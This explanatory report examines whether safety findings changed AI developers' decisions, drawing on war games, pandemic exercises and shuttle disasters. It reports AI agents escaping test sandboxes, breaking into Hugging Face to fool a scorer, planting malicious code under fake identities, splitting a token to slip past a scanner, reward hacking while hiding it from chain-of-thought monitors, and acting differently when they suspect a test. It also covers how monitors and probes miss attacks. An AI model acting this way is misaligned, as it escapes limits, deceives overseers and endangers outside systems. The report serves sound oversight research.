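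The officials also lacked an acceptable alternative. Kempster (1985) interviewed Robert Johnson for *1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM*. Johnson, a former State Department official, had led a study that included a war game with similar results. He said policymakers wouldn't accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to a communist takeover, and he admitted that his committee couldn't suggest another way to prevent a takeover. OpenAI was able and willing to fix the flaw CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but the war gamers could only tell officials that a policy they were committed to would probably fail.

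The Hoover Institution credits the Sigma games with predicting when the bombing would begin and when marines would land at Da Nang. In Sigma II, though, the scenario given to the players included the marines' deployment, so they did not predict its timing. The game's forecast of how North Vietnam would respond was more useful.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of an influenza pandemic. They represented government departments, the health service, prisons and local emergency planners. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 additional deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and resources weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic.

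The government responded by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. The board oversaw a draft emergency law and some work on coping with large numbers of deaths. However, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that much of the other work remained unfinished, including plans to expand health and social care in an emergency. The ministerial committee that had requested the board didn't meet again after February 2017, and the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018.

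Officials had moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. That added to the delay, but the Inquiry concluded that the board wouldn't have finished on time anyway.

In June 2020 a health minister, Lord Bethell, told Parliament that the government had completed the recommendations by spring 2018, according to Hansard (2020), the official record of debates. The UK government also said that it had accepted all 22 and acted on them. But an internal analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) counted eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. An organisation can therefore truthfully say it has acted on every recommendation after completing only about a third of them. An AI developer's statement that it has "addressed" a tester's findings calls for the same caution.

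Completing all 22 would still have left important gaps. Cygnus covered only influenza and began when the disease had already spread, so nobody practised stopping it early. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Alice, dealt with the coronavirus that causes MERS, and its participants discussed quarantine. It produced 12 actions, including a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department never assigned them to anyone.

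The Inquiry concluded that such exercises had become an end in themselves. It still recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the plans and ministers more involved.

### Could a crisis exercise change an AI developer's plans?

No training or release decision at an AI developer is publicly known to have come from a crisis simulation. A simulation might still reveal a problem that is easy to fix. For example, executives rehearsing an incident in which an AI agent starts attacking outside computers at night might discover that nobody on duty has permission to turn it off. The company could give someone that permission the next morning. If the simulation instead gave executives reason to stop training while rivals continued, they would face a harder choice and could dismiss the scenario as unrealistic.

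Attendance would therefore be poor evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a dated list of actions, each with a named person responsible, and a second exercise to check whether the changes worked. Cygnus produced lessons and a board to oversee them, but the work slowed when senior people turned their attention elsewhere.

### A test that reached real people

Testing a model with fewer safeguards can reveal what it is capable of, but it can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI ran its own test comparing seven models on simulated computer networks, using special access from the developers. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally limit hacking, to see what the models could do without those filters.

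According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. These runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

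In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It hadn't specifically told the models how they could use the internet, and an error in some runs made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. UK AISI's monitoring also wasn't designed to follow the test as it ran. But some models broke the rules even when they had the correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

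The incident led to changes in testing. UK AISI said it was adding live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that tasks could be solved as intended. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when testers must stop. Another tester, Irregular, had also let OpenAI models reach the internet by mistake, so UK AISI's incident wasn't the only reason for the review.

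*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later simulation by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour. The order of events alone doesn't show that UK AISI's findings caused the improvement.

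### A model UK AISI couldn't test

Anthropic didn't let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. Anthropic's reason isn't public, and there is no evidence that the July incident was the cause. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it had let UK AISI test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organisations.

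The British government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, and neither side has said the relationship is over. If UK AISI gets access to Mythos 5.1 later, it could still find faults, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before any customer used the model. The 2025 collaborations were voluntary, so even a tester whose earlier findings led a company to rebuild a safeguard is not guaranteed access to the next model.

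## Has interpretability changed what companies train and deploy?

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity. A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token it reads or writes. Most safety tests measure what a model writes or does. Interpretability researchers try to learn from the activations what the model has detected, for instance that a request is an attack or that a situation is a test.

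Two interpretability tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, have come closest to affecting company decisions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one thing they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as fictional content, so that they can find things they didn't know to look for.

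Companies have used probes to greatly reduce the computation needed for misuse filters, and sparse autoencoders to check whether a model's good test results are genuine. There is no public case of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what it found inside a model.

### How a probe works

A simple probe takes four steps.

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle.
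3. Find a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum tends to be positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones.
4. For a new prompt, calculate this score for every token, combine the scores, and act if the result is above a threshold.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave them weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A token with activations of 3 and 1 would score 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4. The standard formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts 4 to a 98% chance of harm. A token with activations of 0.5 and 1 would score −1, which converts to a 27% chance.

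Averaging the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but it fails on long prompts. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 10 tokens scoring 4 each and 990 tokens of harmless code scoring −1 each. The average is −0.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 28%, so a filter with a 50% threshold misses the request. A probe that averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result would give the prompt a score of 4, and the filter would catch it.

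### Cheaper filters for Gemini and Claude

Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into this problem at Google DeepMind when they tried to detect requests for help with hacking (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They compared an averaging probe with a more elaborate one that scores short runs of tokens and learns which tokens matter most. They also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the same prompts.

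| Error | Averaging probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that an AI had newly disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, because Gemini already computes the activations when it answers. In the paper's main results, Flash had a slightly lower overall error than the probe, 2.04% against 2.64%, although the paper in places calls its probes better than the language models. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash. This combination seemed to produce fewer errors than either alone, but the margins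 of uncertainty were wide.

Google put probes like these into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that decision. This change is self-reported, since everyone involved worked for Google. The probes missed more than two-fifths of the newly disguised attacks, and the researchers concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

Anthropic developed a similar filter for Claude, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to use widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a small language model. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the language model 45%.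 Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe would forward about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The probe mainly reduced the computing power required, since a similar two-stage filter without one needed about eight times as much. It contributed less to the fall in refusals. The two-stage filter without a probe had a refusal rate of only 0.036%, compared with 0.073% for the older type of filter in the paper's own measurement. The figures for the new system also come from a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this too is a reported change, but the trial alone doesn't show how the system affected customers.

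Both companies could build these filters without understanding how their models work, because a probe only has to recognise activity that resembles the labelled examples. A probe is also easy to add to an existing product.

### Checking a perfect score

Anthropic used interpretability in 2025 to investigate a suspiciously good test result. It had put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 artificial situations that tempted it to misbehave, and the model never did. But in more than 80% of them, the model wrote that it might be in a test. If it behaved well only because it suspected a test, it might behave worse with real users.

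Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to suppress the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They gave the model two nearly identical sentences, one announcing a fictional scenario and the other a real one, and subtracted the activations for the "real" sentence from those for the "fictional" sentence. The difference roughly represented "this is fictional", so they pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction at every token during the tests. They did the same with features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had grown more active on such tests during training.

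The model then mentioned tests less often, and in the worst case it misbehaved in 8–9% of the situations. In one, it deleted incriminating files, which it had refused to do before. Pushing equally hard on ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

Several details make the 8–9% figure less alarming. It was the highest rate from 14 directions, most of which gave 5% or less. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations without any interference. In separate tests about financial crime, suppressing the suspicion led to no misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it noticed tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* agrees that the experiment doesn't suggest the model is secretly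 misaligned.

The experiment changed how much confidence the test results deserved, but there is no sign that it changed the release. Anthropic chose the model's safeguards by comparing its capabilities with those of earlier models, and released it under the ASL-3 standard it had already used for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not mention any resulting change in training when it explained that decision or the experiment. A rate of 60% might have led to a delay, but the release process had thresholds only for capabilities, so people outside the company can't tell what rate would have been too high.

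Later audits give no clearer example. Anthropic says that its tests of Claude Opus 4.5, including tests of whether the model noticed it was being evaluated, informed its decision to release the model under ASL-3, but it doesn't single out the evidence from the model's internals. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods. But Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, which ordinary tests had measured.

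### Google DeepMind turns away from sparse autoencoders

Interpretability results have had a more direct effect on what researchers work on. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

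The report of this change is believable because the team published a disappointing result about a method it had invested in. The decision was easier than most at stake elsewhere, because it affected the researchers' own time and they had a replacement ready that needed fewer resources.

Later studies mostly supported the decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. The result may not carry over to real models, where the same check isn't possible because nobody has a list of the true features.

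Google's work on probes was used in a product. Four of the eight researchers behind the negative results of March 2025 also worked on the Gemini probes. Those results may therefore have helped produce the filter ten months later, but the only evidence is the order of events and the overlap in researchers.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders in its audits. A probe is the better choice when a company knows what it wants to detect and has examples, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers used the autoencoder to find features that had become more active during training. But the direction they got by comparing two sentences also had strong effects, so the audit relied partly on a simpler method.

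### Hiding a shortcut without removing it

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its activations, but training can make it misleading. In 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* examined whether reading a model's reasoning could catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that, under enough pressure from training, the models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

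This later happened by accident in a small training run at Google. The reward system had access to the model's reasoning and penalised it for discussing shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

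Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought training had removed most of the cheating, when cheating had increased. If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, along with those of a similar run where the reward system couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

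Google has a policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why. The accident supports the policy but may not have led to it.

### The same mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to the reward system more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 near the end of its training.

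Redwood thinks Anthropic could have found the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8% of all samples contained the model's reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 did would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of samples. For rare errors, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the reward changes.

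Redwood contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built software to detect when reasoning had entered training, ran it on past training, and found that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic. Some graders (models that score another model's work) could see the reasoning of the models they were scoring, including in 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

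OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the rewards, and the company's measure of how well monitors could read its models stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant and got a similar result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare but important admissions. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and got a lower reward each time. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, this would happen in 15 episodes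 per million (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times too high). Such a small share might not show up in OpenAI's averages, but a very long training run could still include enough of these episodes to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood thought this kind of suppression was unlikely and put the chance at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post. This reported change was to a document, like most of the changes that followed METR's reviews of Anthropic. The detection software could matter more, because it may stop the mistake from recurring. But OpenAI discovered the errors only by using the software, so the software can't have been a response to them, and Redwood doesn't claim to have prompted it.

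### Papers, a joint statement or accidents?

Research probably did the most to establish that companies shouldn't penalise a model's reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 paper gave them a specific reason not to, and OpenAI had its own interest in following that advice. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI lists monitoring a model's reasoning as one of its layers of defence.

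The paper evidently didn't lead every developer to avoid exposing models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood, this happened with Claude Opus 4, released two months later, because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to avoid it. By 2026 Anthropic was describing similar exposure as a technical error, so its policy had apparently become firmer. METR had recommended such a change after Opus 4's release, but Anthropic hasn't said what led to it.

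In July 2025, researchers from several developers, universities and testing organisations published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They asked developers to measure and report how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement. OpenAI later published such measurements for GPT-6 Astra, then released the model even though they showed that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The statement may have encouraged the reporting, but OpenAI was already studying the subject, and the evidence shows only that the reporting came after the statement.

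The accidents mostly showed that companies weren't reliably following their own policies. They also produced the kind of evidence a company might hesitate to create deliberately in a large model. Redwood warns against focusing only on accidents, because a model may also learn misleading habits from earlier models' outputs, or apply to its reasoning what it learned from rewards for its answers.

Probes could soon raise the same problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says they could be used during training to track harmful behaviour as it happens and to supply part of the training signal. It leaves open whether a probe would still work on a model that was trying to evade it, particularly if the probe's scores had shaped the training. A developer that rewarded a model for low scores could end up with a model that had stopped misbehaving or one whose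 misbehaviour the probe could no longer detect. The developer would need other tests, not used in training, to tell which had happened.

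## Do companies act on warnings only after something goes wrong?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all found that they had accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to the training process. None has reported that these mistakes harmed outsiders, so they could fix them without much pressure. A company has far less choice about whether to act when its models attack somebody else's computers. If developers act on warnings mainly after failures like that, the format of a finding may matter less than what happens to go wrong in the months after it appears.

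### Shocks and ready-made proposals

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He described three largely independent "streams": problems competing for attention, proposals that experts have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds power and what the public wants. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent, a workable proposal exists, and politics favours action. These windows are short, so people with a proposal have to be ready.

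Kingdon thought problems often needed a push to get attention, and he called one kind of push a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that harm an identifiable place or group (or reveal that they could), and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

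Many disasters change very little. School shootings, for example, get enormous attention in the United States but don't often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that one-off events tend to lead to less change than repeated experience of the same problem. They also note that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, since many such laws only add money to existing programmes. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but can't create a policy by itself.

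He also accepts that nobody can tell how much an event will matter until afterwards. This makes the theory easy to confirm, because one can always find a shock before a big change and ignore the shocks that led to no change. A fair test has to consider what a company knew before the shock, which remedies it already had, and whether it ever made similar changes without a shock.

### What OpenAI knew before July

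In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the test weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they did both through a shared service for downloading software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

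- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board. It also saw agents getting onto the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the service, staff found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

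Under Kingdon's theory, we would expect a company to know about a danger but not yet be willing to adopt the remedy. The decision of 27 June looks a little like that. The failure on 5 July was different. Colleagues had seen some of the agents' communication in May, but the leaders handling the failure didn't know how much there had been, so they needed that information more than they needed a disaster to prompt them.

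One useful warning had come from outside OpenAI, when the researchers who built the test suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. But before July, a remark about impossible tasks would have seemed relevant only to scoring. It became clear only after the attack that agents with no legitimate way to succeed might look for other ways.

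It is easy to judge a company's response to warnings too harshly in hindsight, and OpenAI's own documents are inconsistent about whether it should have acted sooner. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have". In any case, the company was slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible on 20 July, about a week after the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

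### What OpenAI changed

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents in tests could reach the shared service | Risky code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers |
| Internet access | Varied by task, with indirect routes that agents could exploit | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled store of web content where a task needs it |
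| Monitoring of reasoning | Covered many training runs and most internal programming, but not these tests | Required for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Serious alerts | Staff advised letting the test continue | Staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Pace of development | Hacking tests resumed two days after the July alert | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run |

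OpenAI says the 20% overhead of the new monitoring is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total. The overhead varies a good deal between tasks. If OpenAI monitored half of its models' work, that would add about 10% to the computing power used to run them.

OpenAI attributed its changes in August to both the attack and Astra's test results, but the dates suggest which of the two led to some of them. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible. It didn't decide that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity until 7 August, and it then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. So the attack probably caused the first restrictions, and the test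 results explain the extra monitoring of Astra. Either could have caused the two-week pause.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the attack. Any company would prefer to say that, but it is partly true, because OpenAI already had many of the remedies. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) covered how to measure whether a model's written reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. OpenAI also had monitors that read this reasoning, but hadn't run them on the hacking tests. The first stage of the new system is a set of probes, like those in Google's and Anthropic's misuse filters.

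This earlier research probably saved OpenAI a lot of time. OpenAI announced the expanded system on 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the attack, and is unlikely to have developed all of it in that time. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may slightly overstate how well they would have worked, since OpenAI improved them after learning what to look for. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even the older monitors might have caught some of it.

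The idea of watching agents closely wasn't new outside OpenAI either. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest this way, and the attack persuaded the company that its tests belonged in that category. This is close to the pattern Kingdon described, in which a remedy is already available and a shock makes it seem worth adopting.

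The attack may have prompted companies to act partly because it wasn't an isolated incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the attack had started a broader change in how AI companies think about building larger models safely. That would be conceptual use, though one anonymous remark is weak evidence for it.

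### Anthropic's overhaul came first

Anthropic made its largest known changes of 2026 to training and security before anyone had discovered a break-in by its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the transfer of about 150 engineers to a security drive that began in early April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer alongside the pauses that followed the break-ins, which makes it easy to get the order wrong.

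Anthropic was concerned about its training environments, the artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards. If a model can cheat at a task, or can't succeed without cheating, training may teach it to cheat. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments, one of the few publicly known cases in which a finding affected a training run so directly.

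By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found the errors that exposed models' reasoning to training. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use. It rebuilt the system behind them and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use only after repairs.

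The security drive took place at the same time. Anthropic had decided that Mythos was a tempting target for thieves and that its defences had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. In addition to the 150 product engineers, it moved some researchers from training models to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams' work included setting the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

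Anthropic did a great deal between the discovery of the faults and the discovery of the break-ins, but its response had gaps. Staff sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about an environment as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The security drive also focused too little on tests, especially those run by outside companies, and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened during such tests.

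The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the earliest of those break-ins happened in April. That break-in can't have prompted the April overhaul, because Anthropic didn't know about it until July. Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and it announced its findings nine days later. This reported change is believable, because anything the search found was bound to embarrass Anthropic. Governments also sometimes change policy because of a disaster in a neighbouring place, as DeLeo and colleagues mention.

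The break-ins led to further changes. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments on such models for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that every task is solvable, and to tell a model "you should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. In the tests that went wrong, Claude had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access.

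Anthropic has tried to show that the spring overhaul helped. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but they were much more concentrated than in any ordinary training run, so it can't show how many incidents the overhaul prevented.

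The overhaul is a reported change because the only account comes from Anthropic, which wrote it when it badly needed to look careful. It still counts against the idea that companies act only after a public disaster. Staff had found that models cheated and that training had picked up the models' reasoning by accident, but if faults that staff find in their own system count as something going wrong, so does nearly every finding in safety research.

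### Two space shuttles

NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised concerns, and both investigations examined how those concerns reached managers.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers on the call objected. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the advice.

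The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, reported in 1986 that NASA's most senior launch officials had never heard about the engineers' objection. The commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA and Thiokol had known about damage to the seals for years and had come to accept it.

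The engineers had stronger evidence than their charts showed. When they discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The Commission added the flights without damage, which made the pattern obvious. Seals had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300.

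The managers overruled the engineers even though few briefings could have been more direct. The engineers had made a clear recommendation to people with the authority to stop the launch, and there was time for questions. A complete chart might have changed some minds, but the warning was already clear without one.

Format had more to do with the loss of Columbia, which broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report included information-design expert Edward Tufte's critique of one slide. The slide's title suggested that the test data left a margin of safety. Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests, so the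 foam was 640 times as large as anything the engineers had data for.

The board thought a senior manager could easily read that slide without realising that lives were in danger. It criticised NASA for relying on slides where it should have used technical papers. However, engineers had also asked three times, separately from the slide, for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers never obtained them.

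The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a deeper explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and widened their idea of what was normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it didn't require anyone to break a rule or hide anything. By January 1986, the engineers who wanted to delay the launch were arguing against conclusions they had helped to reach. The Columbia board saw the same process in NASA's response to foam loss, which had occurred on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures.

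If Vaughan is right, a better chart would have helped only a little, because the people reading it would have weighed it against years of safe landings. OpenAI's decision on 27 June was similar in some ways. Agents had been misusing the shared service for weeks without causing serious harm, and staff let the test run. But a few weeks is a short time for a habit to form, and the staff on call may not have known about the earlier signs.

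The Challenger accident also made an existing remedy urgent. Thiokol had begun redesigning the joint around the seal in 1985, adding steel to hold the joint in place, but NASA kept flying the old design. After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years, and the new joint included a similar feature.

### Decisions without a disaster

OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff because of a near miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one experiment only on internal chat. The model found another instruction telling it to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so it spent an hour looking for a hole in its isolation and published them there. On another task, it split a password-like token in two to get it past a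 security scanner.

OpenAI stopped internal access to the model after incidents like these. It built new tests from the model's actual misbehaviour, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows whole series of actions and can interrupt them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what it missed was minor. The company then restored limited access.

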